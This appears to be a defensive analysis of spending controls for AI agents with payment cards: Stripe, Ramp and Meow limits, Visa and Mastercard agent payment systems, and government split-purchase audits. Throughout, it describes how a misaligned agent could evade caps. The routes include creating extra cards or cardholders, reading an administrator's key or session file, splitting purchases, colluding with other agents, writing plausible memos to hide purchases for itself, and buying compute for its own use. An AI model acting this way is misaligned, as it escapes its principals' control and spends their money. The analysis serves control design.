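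Stripe requires human confirmation for some actions by agents that connect through a user's login. The agent supplies a link, a person reviews the request in Stripe's dashboard, and the agent tries again with an approval token. If nobody approves the request within 24 hours, it expires. Stripe marks refunds, transfers and currency conversions as needing this step. Card creation isn't marked. Account-specific rules can add other actions, but a company can't assume that Stripe will ask a person before an agent creates a card.

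Meow sells business accounts that agents can operate. An agent that issues a card also chooses its monthly cap; Meow's example is a $5,000 card for a software subscription. Writing for Meow, Arvanaghi (2026) explains in *Permissions, Toggles, and Caps* that the customer must first switch on card issuance, which is off in a new account. The agent receives a token instead of the card number, which the customer reveals in the dashboard. So a person probably has to act before the agent can use a new card at an ordinary checkout.

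Meow's documentation is inconsistent about whether a person must also approve card spending. Arvanaghi (2026), in *Meow’s AI Agent Banking Security Architecture*, says that limits and category rules replace approval of each card transaction. The same article later lists card spending among the operations that require human approval by default. The first account fits better with how cards work, because an issuer has only seconds to respond to a merchant.

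### Ceilings and how an agent could get around them

At Stripe, replacing a card doesn't reset its limit, so an agent that replaces a $500 card four times can still spend only $500. But an agent that creates five separate $500 cards could spend $2,500, so the company also needs a cardholder limit, which caps total spending across all of a cardholder's cards.

Creating a new cardholder would get around both rules. The sample record in Stripe's *The Cardholder object* has an empty list of spending limits, so a company presumably has to add a limit to each cardholder it creates. The sample cardholder is also disabled because it lacks details such as a name and a record of accepting the terms. Requiring these details may slow down the creation of cardholders, but it doesn't limit what they spend.

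Stripe offers restricted keys, each with its own list of permissions, so whether an agent can create a cardholder depends on its key. The `issuing_card_write` permission covers creating and updating cards, including changing their limits. A company therefore can't use permissions alone to let an agent create cards but not raise their limits. A separate permission, `issuing_cardholder_write`, covers creating and updating cardholders. An agent with only the card permission can create many cards with high limits, but it still can't spend more than the cardholder's limit.

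Stripe also limits the whole card program. Stripe's *Issuing for your business* lists the defaults for its standard program, which include weekly limits of 25 new cards and $5,000 of spending. Under these defaults, an agent with 20 new cards could spend no more than $5,000 in total that week, even without a cardholder limit. Stripe will raise or remove these limits on request, and it describes its custom programs as unlimited.

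The difference between the permissions can be large. Suppose a company sets a cardholder limit of $1,000 a month, and a bookkeeper reads January's statement in mid-February, about 45 days after the month began. With only the card permission, the agent can spend $2,000 before detection (S). If it also has the cardholder permission, it can get around the cardholder limit, and the next limit is the program's. If that limit is $5,000 a week, the agent could spend about $32,000 in the same 45 days, 16 times as much.

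It also matters whether a ceiling is daily or monthly. Meow's example of a per-agent limit is $10,000 a day, which allows $300,000 over 30 days. An agent with that limit could issue 60 cards of $5,000 a month before the daily limit restricted its monthly total, and Meow describes no limit on the number of cards. Its account-wide ceiling for all agents combined is also daily, with $100,000 as the example. A company that wanted to hold an agent to $5,000 a month with a daily ceiling would have to set it at about $167, which would block many ordinary purchases. A monthly ceiling would suit that company better. *Spend Limits*, from the payments company Wise, describes both daily and monthly limits shared by all cards under one profile.

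### What Ramp's scopes allow

At Ramp, the fund's limit caps spending on the agent's single-use cards, so an agent that could raise that limit could spend more. Ramp controls what programs can do through scopes, which are permissions attached to an access token. Ramp's *Authorization* explains that a scope's name gives a resource and an operation. For example, `transactions:read` lets a program see transactions but not change them. Ramp fixes the scopes when it issues a token, and a program that needs more scopes has to get a new token.

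According to Ramp, an agent needs `cards:read_agentic` to use the agent-card functions. Any write request also needs `spend_limits:write`, and generating a card is presumably a write request. Ramp's guide shows only that agent-card writes require `spend_limits:write`, though the name suggests that it lets an agent change limits.

Ramp lists another scope, `limits:write`, for creating and modifying spending limits. The list isn't exhaustive and omits `spend_limits:write`, so it's unclear from the documentation whether the two scopes overlap. If `spend_limits:write` also covers changes to funds, an agent that can buy something might be able to raise its own limit. A company could check by trying to raise a fund's limit with the agent's token in Ramp's sandbox, a test environment that doesn't affect live data.

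An agent at Ramp acts with the role of the person who connected it, so that person's authority over limits matters too. According to Ramp's *Temporary changes to spending limits on your card or funds*, an employee who needs a temporarily higher limit has to submit a request for an approver to review. This review may offer little protection if the agent acts as someone who can approve requests. It would be safer to connect the agent through an employee with no authority over limits.

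Some permissions also limit how much an agent can spend. In Meow's *The Permissions Model for Agentic Banking*, a token can have a per-payment cap and a daily cap. If the per-payment cap is $10,000, Meow's server rejects a request for $25,001 before it reaches the payment system. Arvanaghi says the agent can't later expand the token's permissions or raise its caps.

### Session files and the keys that set limits

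Restricting an agent's token does little if the agent can also read a more powerful one. Ramp explains that a person can run an agent on a remote server by signing in on their own computer and copying the session file to the server. Ramp says most production users do this. Whoever holds the file can act as that person, within the session's scopes, without signing in again. Daily use keeps the session alive indefinitely. Ramp tells customers to treat the file like a credential. Copying an administrator's file to the agent's server could give the agent far more authority than it needs to buy supplies.

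Stripe's MCP sessions end 14 days after a person authorizes them, however often the agent uses them. If a company forgot about an agent with a limit of $100 a day, the agent could spend at most about $1,400 through the session before someone had to authorize it again. The expiry doesn't stop an agent that has copied its card number, because the card works without the session.

For agents that need lasting access, Stripe offers agent API keys with permissions that the company selects. From December 2026, its MCP server will reject full-access secret keys. That change doesn't cover programs that call the API directly, and Stripe's sample code for card programs uses the account's secret key to create cards, read their numbers and change their limits. One sample program cuts a card's monthly limit from $500 to $400 as spending approaches $500, and the same command with a larger number would raise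 the limit.

A company that put this code and its key on the agent's own server would give the agent control of the limits as well as the card. An agent that can run commands there may be able to read any file its software can read, and an instruction not to use the key wouldn't stop a misaligned agent. The company should keep the limit-setting key on a separate system that the agent can't reach.

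### Separation of duties

Under the general principle that accountants call separation of duties, the person who authorizes spending shouldn't also be the one who spends. An employee who can both raise a card's limit and use the card can take more money without anyone's help. If one person sets the limit and another uses the card, they would have to collude, or one would have to deceive the other.

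Arvanaghi similarly argues that relying on an AI agent to enforce its own limits is "asking for an honor system". Meow has a product to sell, but the argument is sound regardless. Mercury's agent cards apply the principle well, because the agent can create one kind of card but spend only from another.

Splitting card issuing and buying between two agents offers less protection if both run on the same model, because an issuing agent with the same fault might grant whatever the buying agent requests. A person or an ordinary program with fixed rules is more independent of the buying agent.

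### Reasons to let agents issue cards

Companies still have practical reasons to let agents create cards. Ferraro (2025) says in *Introducing Privacy MCP* that the connector "removes the manual layer" from tasks customers could already do in Privacy.com's app. Her examples include creating a single-use card with a $50 limit and pausing every open card. Meow suggests that agents issue cards for software subscriptions, small purchases of computing time, and contractors' expenses.

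Issuing a card for each task can also make payments safer. Suppose an agent makes 40 purchases a day at $50 each. If a person has to create every card, the company will probably give the agent one reusable card with a limit of $2,000 a day. A thief who gets the card number could spend up to $2,000 a day until someone freezes the card. If the agent creates a single-use card for each purchase, a leaked number exposes at most $50.

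If a firm ceiling of $2,000 a day covers all of an agent's cards, letting the agent issue them reduces the risk from thieves without increasing the amount a misaligned agent could spend. Letting an agent issue cards without such a ceiling could expose the whole account.

The ceiling must still be high enough for the company's purchases. Forty purchases a day require 280 cards and $14,000 a week, which would exceed both of Stripe's standard weekly limits. Asking Stripe for limits slightly above what the work requires would be safer than having them removed.

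A company can also get most of the speed without giving the agent a key that creates cards, by putting a small program between the agent and the issuer. The agent would submit an order, and the program would check the price, the seller and the agent's remaining budget before creating a single-use card for the price of the order. Only the program would have the issuing key, and a person would need to review only orders outside the rules. Ramp's agent cards already work much like this, with the rules set in the fund, as long as the agent's scopes don't let it change them.

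## Spending controls in Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay

An issuer enforces its limits without knowing what the customer asked for. Visa Intelligent Commerce, which Ramp uses for its agent cards, and Mastercard Agent Pay are systems for AI agents that record the customer's instruction and link it to the payment. If the network declines a purchase that doesn't match the instruction, the instruction limits what the agent can spend. If the network approves the purchase and only keeps the record, the customer has better evidence for a dispute, but the merchant may already have the money.

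### Tokens tied to an agent

Both networks replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that the network can translate back into the real one. Phones already use tokens for contactless payments, and Mastercard (2025) says its agentic tokens build on that technology.

According to Visa, an agent's token works only when that agent is buying for the user. "Agent" here means a product, such as a shopping assistant, and probably not one running copy of it. In Visa's integration guide, the company behind a single branded agent holds the identifier needed to request tokens. A company that connects many agents can hold one identifier for all of them and then includes a relationship ID on every call, presumably to show which agent the call is for.

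This makes a stolen token much less useful to a thief, but it doesn't stop a misaligned agent from misusing a token that was issued to it. Such an agent would also pass the check in Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, which helps merchants tell Visa-approved agents from other bots. Only the conditions on the purchase can limit it.

### A purchase through Visa

Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) gives the example of a customer who asks an agent for black running shoes and sets a limit of $150.

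The customer first adds a card, and Visa creates a token for it. The issuer may ask for a one-time passcode. The customer then sets up a passkey, a credential stored on their phone or computer that they use to approve requests. This setup happens once per card.

The customer approves the shoe request with the passkey, and the agent registers the request with Visa as an instruction. The instruction must include a currency, a description, an expiry time and a maximum amount, which Visa calls the decline threshold. A merchant's name and a quantity are optional. Visa returns an ID for the instruction.

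The agent then shows the customer some shoes. Suppose the customer picks a $120 pair and chooses a card. The agent asks Visa for payment credentials, sending the instruction's ID, the total, and the merchant's name, web address and country. Listing the products is optional. Visa returns the credentials, and the agent enters them at the merchant's checkout.

From there the payment takes the usual route to the issuer. After it goes through, the agent reports the merchant and amount to Visa.

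### What Visa checks

Visa describes two comparisons on its product page, both of which take place before the issuer approves anything. Visa matches the agent's request for credentials to the customer's instruction, and it matches the merchant's authorization request to the agent's request. In the shoe example, the first comparison should stop the agent from getting credentials for $200, and the second should stop the merchant from charging $200 on credentials for $120.

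Visa's documents are less clear about what happens when the amounts don't match. The name "decline threshold" suggests that the purchase is declined, but the guide doesn't specify which company declines it or at which step. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* describes dollar limits and merchant categories that load "directly into VisaNet", Visa's processing system, so the amount is probably a cap at authorization. A merchant may still capture more afterwards, as with a restaurant tip.

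The merchant condition is weaker. An agent identifies a shop by its name and web address, while the shop's acquirer uses its own identifiers. Visa says the system needs a mechanism for linking the two, and it describes the product as still in development and deployment. Without that link, Visa could compare the amounts but might not be able to tell whether the right shop was charging the card. If the instruction doesn't name a merchant, the agent chooses one, and the comparison shows only that the agent paid the shop it said it would pay.

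The authorization request still doesn't describe the goods, so $120 headphones from the shoe shop would match on amount, merchant and date. The customer would have to notice the difference. In Visa's example, the merchant emails an order confirmation to the customer, who would probably see the mistake that day. A company whose agent has its own email address might not see it for weeks.

The customer's approval may also be weaker than it looks, because the agent's software sends Visa the limit for the instruction and supplies the total and merchant name when it starts a passkey check. A customer who asked for a $150 limit can catch an agent that registers $500 if the passkey window shows those details. Otherwise, the passkey proves only that the customer was there and approved something.

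Visa's guide allows a repeating instruction for weekly purchases, but it doesn't explain whether the threshold applies to each purchase or to all of them together. Over 12 weeks, an instruction with a $100 threshold could allow $1,200 in total or only $100.

### Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent

A purchase through Mastercard Agent Pay works similarly. Mastercard recognizes the agent and provides an agentic token, which the agent uses to pay a retailer. According to Mastercard, the retailer can also see purchase intent data, which covers the basket's contents, transaction limits and how long the purchase is valid. Mastercard says the tokens allow "programmable transaction-level controls", which could include caps. But it describes the intent data mainly as information for the retailer and an audit trail that may help with disputes.

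Eco, a payments company, makes a stronger claim, that Mastercard checks the policy attached to a token before approving a payment. That would make the policy a cap on what the agent can spend. But Eco doesn't run the network, so its account is weak evidence of which payments Mastercard actually declines.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*, a draft standard published in March 2026, addresses this more directly. It sets out a chain of signed records that lets other companies check whether an agent stayed within the customer's instruction. In one example, a customer asks for a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse.

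The chain has three layers in this case:

1. A credential provider, which vouches for the customer's card, signs a record that links the customer and the card's last four digits to a key on the customer's device. This record lasts about a year.
2. The customer's device signs the conditions, including the $300 limit and the permitted shop, and names the agent's key. These conditions last between 24 hours and 30 days.
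3. The agent picks the products and signs two records, one of the payment for the network and one of the checkout for the merchant. They last about five minutes, and a matching code shows that both concern the same checkout.

If the customer is present, the chain is shorter because the customer's device signs the final basket and price, and the agent only passes them on. The signature is valid for about 15 minutes, so the agent can change very little.

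This arrangement deals with one of the doubts about Visa's instructions. The agent can't change $300 to $3,000 without invalidating the customer's signature, so anyone who checks the chain can detect the change. The protection still depends on what the customer's device displays before signing, and an agent that can operate the device might be able to get a signature for anything.

Under the draft, software can enforce the conditions on amount, payee and merchant when the agent pays. Product name, brand, color and size are only for information. If an agent bought an expensive racket of the wrong brand, the purchase would pass the enforceable checks, but the record would help the customer show the mistake later. The draft does not cover how companies should resolve such disputes.

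Different companies also see different parts of the record. The draft works with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's protocol for purchases by agents. According to AP2's documentation, the merchant receives the checkout record, while the network, the credential provider and the merchant's payment processor receive the payment record. Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* explains that no single participant sees everything. This protects the customer's privacy, but it also means the network may be able to check the price without knowing what was in the basket.

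The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that, when an agent buys on its own, the Verifiable Intent record gives the merchant enough information to judge whether to ask for further confirmation. The merchant knows what was in the basket but also wants the sale. It may well ask if it worries about chargebacks, but a careless merchant may not, so a principal shouldn't treat this step as a spending cap.

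### Which conditions work as caps

The table gives the most likely reading of both systems. Its Mastercard entries describe the Verifiable Intent draft, which Mastercard planned to build into Agent Pay after publishing it.

| Condition | Who can check it | When | Likely result of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | Visa or Mastercard, and the merchant | Before payment | The agent can't pay |
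| Amount of one purchase | Visa or Mastercard | At Visa, when the agent requests credentials and at authorization; at Mastercard, when the agent pays | Decline |
| Merchant | Visa or Mastercard | The same moments | Decline, if the network can match the merchant's identifiers |
| Expiry time | Visa or Mastercard | Before payment | Decline |
| Type of goods | The merchant or the customer | At checkout or after delivery | Usually only evidence for a dispute |
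| Total over many purchases | The issuer | At authorization | Decline, if the issuer has set such a limit |

The fifth row is important if an agent is misaligned. Such an agent could try to buy computing time for itself from a cloud company its principal already uses, for an amount the instruction allows. The network can limit the purchase to the approved amount, but it would have difficulty telling whether the computing is for the principal's work or the agent's.

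### The instruction and the running total

Network conditions can still considerably reduce how much an agent can spend. Suppose a company gives an agent a card with an issuer's limit of $3,000 a month, and employees approve instructions worth only $600 in January. If the card works only through those instructions and the network declines everything outside them, the agent can spend at most $600 that month. With the issuer's limit alone, it could spend the whole $3,000, including $2,400 on things nobody had asked for. The network conditions therefore reduce January's contribution to S, the amount the agent can spend before detection, from $3,000 to $600.

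The share that can pass as legitimate, L, may also fall, because a reviewer can compare each charge with a request that the agent didn't write. How far it falls depends on how precise the requests are. Far fewer charges would fit "two toner cartridges for the office printer" than "supplies as needed".

The issuer's limit is better at stopping a series of purchases that each look fine. If employees approve fifty $100 instructions in a month, the network might accept all of them, for a total of $5,000, while the issuer would stop the agent at about $3,000.

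A recorded instruction can include a budget too. A draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, lists budgets and recurrence among the conditions in Verifiable Intent. AP2's *Payment Mandate* has a condition called Agent Recurrence, which sets out when an agent may use the same authority again. But to enforce a signed budget, some company has to keep track of the earlier payments. A merchant can't do this for an agent that shops at several merchants, because it doesn't see the other sales, but the network or the issuer could.

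Without such a count, a long-lived instruction might only loosely limit total spending. If an agent could reuse a $300 condition once a day for 30 days, it could spend $9,000, with each purchase still within the amount the customer signed.

The line between network and issuer controls is also becoming less clear. In October 2026, Visa announced tools for commercial virtual cards, including controls on spending, merchant category, location and timing that apply before a payment is approved. A company could combine such controls with instructions and an issuer's monthly limit, and the strictest would apply.

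### Agents with tokens for several cards

A customer can enroll more than one card with the same agent. In Visa's guide, the agent shows the customer's tokenized cards at checkout and the customer picks one. The cards may not all be Visa cards. Intelligent Commerce Connect, which Visa announced on April 8, 2026 (PYMNTS, *Visa Aims to Give Businesses Agentic Commerce On-Ramp*), lets agents pay with both Visa and non-Visa cards through one connection (The Paypers, *Visa rolls out Intelligent Commerce Connect*).

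When an agent has cards from different issuers, the limits add up, as they do for several cards from one issuer, so three cards with limits of $3,000 a month put $9,000 a month at risk. But no single issuer can cap the total. An issuer that declines a purchase because its card has reached the monthly limit doesn't know that the agent can try another bank's card. Visa could in principle add up spending on its own tokens, but a purchase on a Mastercard token doesn't pass through Visa's network.

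Instructions limit this exposure better than card limits do. At Visa, the agent must name one tokenized card when it registers an instruction, so a single $150 instruction should expose only $150, however many cards the customer has enrolled. AP2 similarly lets the customer restrict a payment to certain cards. Exposure still adds up across instructions, however. If the agent gets three $150 instructions approved on three cards, the combined exposure is $450, and no issuer sees more than $150 of it.

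The easiest remedy is to enroll only one card, with a monthly limit that suits the agent's work. A company that needs several cards could use its own approval program to track total spending across them.

### Live use and testing

Both systems are past the announcement stage, but there is little evidence of ordinary use. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in April 2025 and added developer tools that September, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Pushes Agentic Pay Global Ahead of Holiday Season*. Verifiable Intent was still a version 0.1 draft in April 2026. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* names Google, IBM, Fiserv and Checkout.com among the companies that committed to support it.

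Visa released its developer guide as a pilot in September 2025. In June 2026, it announced a partnership with OpenAI to help developers and merchants accept payments that agents start (PYMNTS, *Visa and OpenAI Unlock Agentic Commerce*, 2026). By October, Visa also had a live pilot in which agents paid approved business invoices through suppliers' websites. But *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported on October 28 that the volume of purchases by agents remained low.

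Visa's largest test program is called Agentic Ready. In November 2026, Visa (2026) counted more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets and more than 140 merchant-side participants, including Stripe and PayPal. These counts don't measure how much agents spend. Vietnam Investment Review's *Visa expands Agentic Ready to help scale AI commerce in Asia-Pacific* says the issuer phase in that region runs in a "controlled, production-grade environment". The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance* reports that the payment processor Worldline completed live purchases by agents in several European markets in the summer of 2026.

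The merchant phase of Agentic Ready tests whether companies can recognize, authenticate and process an agent's payment. A payment from a misaligned agent with a valid token could pass all three tests, so success in the program is little evidence that the network would decline a payment outside the user's instructions.

A company can test part of this in Visa's sandbox, which uses test data. It could register an instruction for $100 at one shop, then make three separate requests for credentials: one for $101, one for another shop, and one after the expiry time. If Visa refused all three, the first comparison would be working as a cap, at least in the sandbox. The second comparison is harder to test because it needs a cooperating merchant to submit a charge for $101 on credentials for $100. That test would be more convincing on the live network, where the company could see whether the charge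 was declined or only recorded.

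## Split purchases and card testing

An agent with a limit of $100 per purchase can spend $1,000 by buying ten times. Auditors call it a split purchase when a buyer divides one purchase into several to keep each part under a limit. Most of the public evidence on splitting comes from the US government, whose employees buy routine supplies with purchase cards that have a per-purchase limit.

That limit is called the micropurchase threshold. Below it, a federal employee can usually pay by card without following the competition and contracting rules that apply to larger purchases. The threshold was $2,500 in 2006 and $10,000 in 2023. An employee may therefore split a purchase just to avoid paperwork, and auditors have found many purchases that appear to have been split.

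### Potential splits at Veterans Affairs

The Office of Inspector General, the independent auditor of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), analyzed card purchases from July 2022 through June 2023 for its *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2024). During that year, 11,846 cardholders made 6.5 million purchases worth $5.5 billion. The auditor identified 12,144 potential split purchases, made up of more than 47,000 transactions worth over $188 million. These accounted for 0.73 percent of transactions and 3.43 percent of spending.

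These are only potential splits, because the reviewers did not examine individual transactions. They grouped purchases with the same date, cardholder and card number that together exceeded $10,000. This rule would wrongly include a hospital employee who bought $6,000 of bandages from one seller and $5,000 of chairs from another on the same day. It would also miss an employee who split a bill by paying half on Monday and half on Tuesday.

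VA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2019 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2020) reports a much higher count of 226,433 potential splits, worth about $564.7 million. Much of the difference arises because it counts single transactions, while the later review's 12,144 are groups of about four transactions each. Those groups contain 47,000 transactions in total, so the number of transactions fell by almost 80 percent between the two reviews. Their value fell by two-thirds.

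The matching rule also changed. The earlier review required purchases to share a merchant name, a date and a card number. The later rule, as VA OIG describes it, doesn't require the same merchant. Any group that met the old rule would also meet the new one, so the change should, if anything, have increased the number of purchases flagged. VA OIG doesn't explain why the number fell instead. Employees may have split fewer purchases, or the reviewers may have applied the new rule more narrowly than they described it.

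The table adds figures from two VA OIG reports, *Annual Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Programs* (2019) and *Fiscal Year 2020 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2021). Federal fiscal years begin in October.

| Period | Limit per purchase | Potential split transactions | Share of all transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2017 | $3,500 | 834,222 | 12.4% |
| Fiscal year 2018 | $3,500, then $10,000 from June | 700,808 | 9.9% |
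| Fiscal year 2019 | $10,000 | 226,433 | 3.2% |
| Fiscal year 2020 | $10,000, then $20,000 from March | Over 116,000 | 1.8% |
| July 2022 to June 2023 | $10,000 | Over 47,000 | 0.73% |

The higher limits explain some of the decline. Two $2,000 purchases from one shop on one day counted as a potential split when the limit was $3,500, but not after the limit rose to $10,000. The counts up to 2020 are therefore poor evidence that cardholders became more careful.

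Ordinary work also produces many same-day matches. VA OIG flagged about 1.8 million VA purchases from fiscal year 2019, a quarter of the total, as potential duplicate payments because they matched another purchase on date, merchant, card number and amount. With so many matches, most were probably separate orders for the same item, and the potential splits may include a similar share of false alarms.

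### Two payments, one minute apart

The accounting firm Sikich tested 49 high-risk purchases from fiscal year 2024 for *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA). One cardholder, who had a limit of $5,000 per purchase, paid a merchant $3,209.77 and $2,584.94, one minute apart, for a truck shipment from two locations in Los Angeles to a presidential library. The merchant invoiced the two amounts together, and both were on the same purchase request. They totaled $5,794.71, which was $794.71 over the limit.

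The card's $5,000 limit had no effect because each payment was below it. Even the $3,500 limit that applied to most NARA cardholders would have allowed both payments. A limit of $5,000 a day would have stopped the second payment, but only until the next day.

VA OIG's matching rule would also have missed this pair, because it flags totals above $10,000. To find such cases, an auditor has to compare the spending on each card with that card's limit.

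Single-use cards make this kind of search harder. If an agent had paid for the shipment with two of Ramp's single-use cards, each issued for the exact amount, the payments would have had different card numbers, and a rule that matches card numbers would not have linked them. A company that gives its agents single-use cards should group purchases by agent or by fund instead.

### How much abuse the audits found

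A split purchase breaks the rules, but the agency may still get something it needs. In its *Review of Potential Misuse of Purchase Cards* (2017), VA OIG found 18 split purchases worth about $73,000 in one of VA's regional networks. The cardholders didn't clearly understand what a split purchase was. Officials had also failed to question routine purchases of restroom supplies, which continued for years after the contract for them expired.

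The findings in New Jersey were more serious. After a criminal investigation of card abuse in the engineering service of VA's health system there, auditors checked the system's other services. VA OIG's *Review of Potential Inappropriate Split Purchasing at VA New Jersey Health Care* reports that they judged 64 of 76 sampled transactions to be inappropriate splits, made by 19 cardholders in six services. From this sample, VA OIG estimated that staff made about 4,750 split purchases, worth $8.9 million, in 18 months. Oversight was so weak that managers couldn't determine whether the health system had received everything it paid for.

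The 84 percent rate in New Jersey is a poor guide to other hospitals because New Jersey was already under suspicion. In St. Louis, VA OIG investigated an allegation about purchases from one vendor and found that 25 of 268, or about 9 percent, were split purchases. That case also began with a complaint, so the rate across VA could be even lower.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sampled transactions from almost $14 billion of federal purchase card activity for its report *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008). It estimated that 41 percent of transactions lacked proper authorization or evidence that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods.

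GAO also searched the data for suspicious purchases. An employee of the Department of Agriculture had bought a Toyota Land Cruiser with three checks drawn on a purchase-card account, because its price exceeded the limit for one check. A postmaster had charged two internet dating services to his card for 15 months, in amounts small enough that he didn't need to split them. Those were the only charges on his monthly statements, yet the Postal Service authorized and paid every one.

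Nine years later, GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) found little evidence of improper or potentially fraudulent micropurchases. GAO tested a random sample of 300 of the more than 17 million purchases made in fiscal year 2014, and also searched selected categories for suspicious purchases. It estimated that 22 percent of the micropurchases lacked complete documents for the approval process.

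The two reports' figures, 41 percent and 22 percent, aren't directly comparable, because the later report covered only small purchases and tested different documents. GAO designed the 2008 work to test controls and find examples, and warned that the results couldn't show the overall extent of abuse. Controls may also have improved, because the government had added training, monitoring tools and guidance since 2008.

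The 2017 sample was also too small to rule out rare fraud. If one purchase in a thousand were fraudulent, a random sample of 300 would include no fraud about 74 percent of the time. Federal agencies spent $8.7 billion on micropurchases in fiscal year 2014, so fraud at that rate would have cost about $8.7 million if the fraudulent purchases were of average size. GAO's targeted searches might have found some of this fraud, but they covered only selected categories.

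These audits are better evidence about how well the limit works than about what a misaligned agent would do under it. Most federal cardholders probably don't want to steal, and many of those who split purchases seem to have wanted supplies without delay. But they could split purchases easily, and their agencies often discovered it months or years later. Employees also often leave records incomplete, which is one of the warning signs GAO looked for. An agent could avoid it by writing a plausible request and memo for every purchase, including the ones it made for itself.

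### The one-dollar limits of 2025

In February 2025, the US government cut the limit on many of its employees' cards to one dollar, with exceptions for critical work. This was close to a total cap because few sellers would have accepted a purchase split into one-dollar payments. The average card purchase at the Department of Veterans Affairs was about $847 in the year to June 2023, so splitting it would have taken about 847 payments.

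A limit this low also stops legitimate purchases. VA's cardholders made about 26,000 purchases per working day in the year to June 2023. If a one-dollar limit had applied to all of them, employees would have had to pay another way or go without.

GAO reported in 2008 that the General Services Administration, which manages the government's card program, claimed cards saved about $1.8 billion a year compared with paper-based purchasing. At that rate, a month without cards across the government would cost about $150 million, plus any harm from delayed work. The true cost could be quite different, because the figure is old and the agency was assessing its own program.

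A one-dollar per-purchase limit might restrict an AI agent less than it restricts an employee. Some online services charge by the request, and software can make small payments all day. At one dollar a minute, an agent could spend $1,440 in 24 hours without exceeding the limit. Card fees discourage most sellers from accepting such small payments, but a company shouldn't rely on that to control spending.

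### Card testing across many websites

Card testing, which means trying many card details or small charges to find out which cards work, has a similar counting problem. Websites try to prevent it by limiting the number of attempts. *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?* (Ali, Arief and colleagues, 2017) examined whether those limits still worked when someone spread the attempts over many sites.

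The researchers, most of them at Newcastle University, selected 400 of the most popular commercial websites and were able to test 389. They used only their own cards, including seven Visa cards. Forty-seven of the sites used 3-D Secure identity checks and were safe from this kind of testing. The limits at the other 342 were as follows:

| Attempts allowed at one site | Number of sites |
|---|---|
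| Up to 5 | 27 |
| 6 to 10 | 276 |
| 11 to 50 | 33 |
| No limit | 6 |

Each site counted only the attempts made there, so the 276 sites that allowed at least six attempts each would together have allowed at least 1,656 on a single card. The researchers made more than 11,000 attempts to find one of the security details on their Visa cards. They met no central limit and eventually found the correct value for every card.

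Mastercard's network detected the testing after fewer than ten attempts, even when they were spread across several websites. Visa's network did not, though the websites were the same, so the difference must have been in the networks. Apparently only Mastercard was counting the attempts on a card across websites.

Ali and colleagues notified Visa and 36 of the affected sites. Four weeks later, eight of those sites had changed their checks. One replaced unlimited attempts with a limit of 100 per card in 24 hours, and two others allowed five attempts per IP address in 24 hours. Even a strict limit at one site wouldn't have solved the problem, because a card tester could continue at another.

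These results are about ten years old. According to Ramp, 3-D Secure now affects purchases in Britain and several other markets, so a new study would probably find more protected sites there than the original 12 percent. The result for Visa describes its network before 2017 and may no longer hold.

An agent with a valid card has no reason to test it, but the study is still relevant because each website counted only the attempts made on its own site. Similarly, an agent that makes one purchase at each of 20 shops would look like an ordinary customer to every shop, even if it spent far more in total than the principal intended.

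### The unit over which a limit counts

A limit applies separately to each unit it counts over, which may be a purchase, a shop, a card or a day. If the limit is K dollars per unit and the agent can use m units, then:

*Total spending ≤ m × K*

The calculation for an agent that can create its own cards also works for other kinds of limit. Suppose an agent has five cards and buys from 20 shops over 30 days. The table shows how much it could spend under a $100 limit, depending on what the limit applies to. The limits for a shop, a card and the whole budget cover the full 30 days.

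| Unit | Number of units | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|---|
| One purchase | As many as it makes | No fixed total |
| One day | 30 | $3,000 |
| One shop | 20 | $2,000 |
| One card | 5 | $500 |
| The whole budget | 1 | $100 |

A buyer can get around a per-purchase limit by splitting a purchase into smaller payments, because the issuer checks the size of each payment separately. Splitting doesn't get around a limit on total spending, because the payments still add up to the same amount. NARA's shipment would use $5,794.71 of a budget however many payments the cardholder split it into.

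This greatly affects S, the amount an agent can spend before detection. An agent whose only limit is $100 per purchase could spend $48,000 in eight hours by making a $100 purchase every minute, if the account held enough money and no fraud check stopped it. Adding a $1,000 monthly limit would stop the agent after about ten purchases.

The monthly limit has to be high enough for the agent's work. VA's average cardholder spent about $39,000 a month in the year to June 2023. A monthly limit of $10,000, equal to the limit on one purchase, would have stopped that cardholder in about eight days. A monthly limit of $40,000 would have let the cardholder keep working, but one bad purchase could use up all of it, so a company should keep the per-purchase limit too. An agent would then have to make many payments to spend a lot, which someone might notice.

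A company can also base its approval rules on total spending. If an agent needs approval only for purchases above $500, it can make any number of $499 purchases without asking. If the company instead requires approval for any purchase that would bring the agent's unapproved spending for the week above $500, the agent has to ask before making a second $499 purchase.

If a company has several agents, they could get around their individual budgets by splitting a purchase. Ten agents with $1,000 each could together pay for something that costs $8,000 without any of them exceeding its budget. They would have to coordinate, which may be easier for agents that run on the same model and can exchange messages. The company can prevent split purchases by capping the agents' combined spending, provided that the cap covers every way they can pay.

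## Merchant-category locks, marketplaces and miscoded sellers

A merchant-category lock limits where an agent can spend its budget. The lock relies on the seller's merchant category code (MCC). The card issuer doesn't choose this code, which describes the seller's business rather than the purchase.

### Who assigns the code

The merchant's acquirer assigns its category code. For a shop with several lines of trade, Visa (2025) usually requires the code for the line with the highest sales. In one of Visa's examples, a shop that sells books, stationery, newspapers and music CDs gets code 5942, for book stores, because books bring in most of its revenue. A card locked to book stores would therefore let an agent buy CDs there, but a card locked to stationery shops would be declined for envelopes.

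Visa makes exceptions for some sales that are easy to abuse. A merchant that sells foreign currency, money orders or cryptocurrency must use code 6051 or 6012 for those sales, even if they are a small part of its business. A lock should therefore work better against these purchases than against purchases of ordinary goods. Ramp also blocks these purchases for agents.

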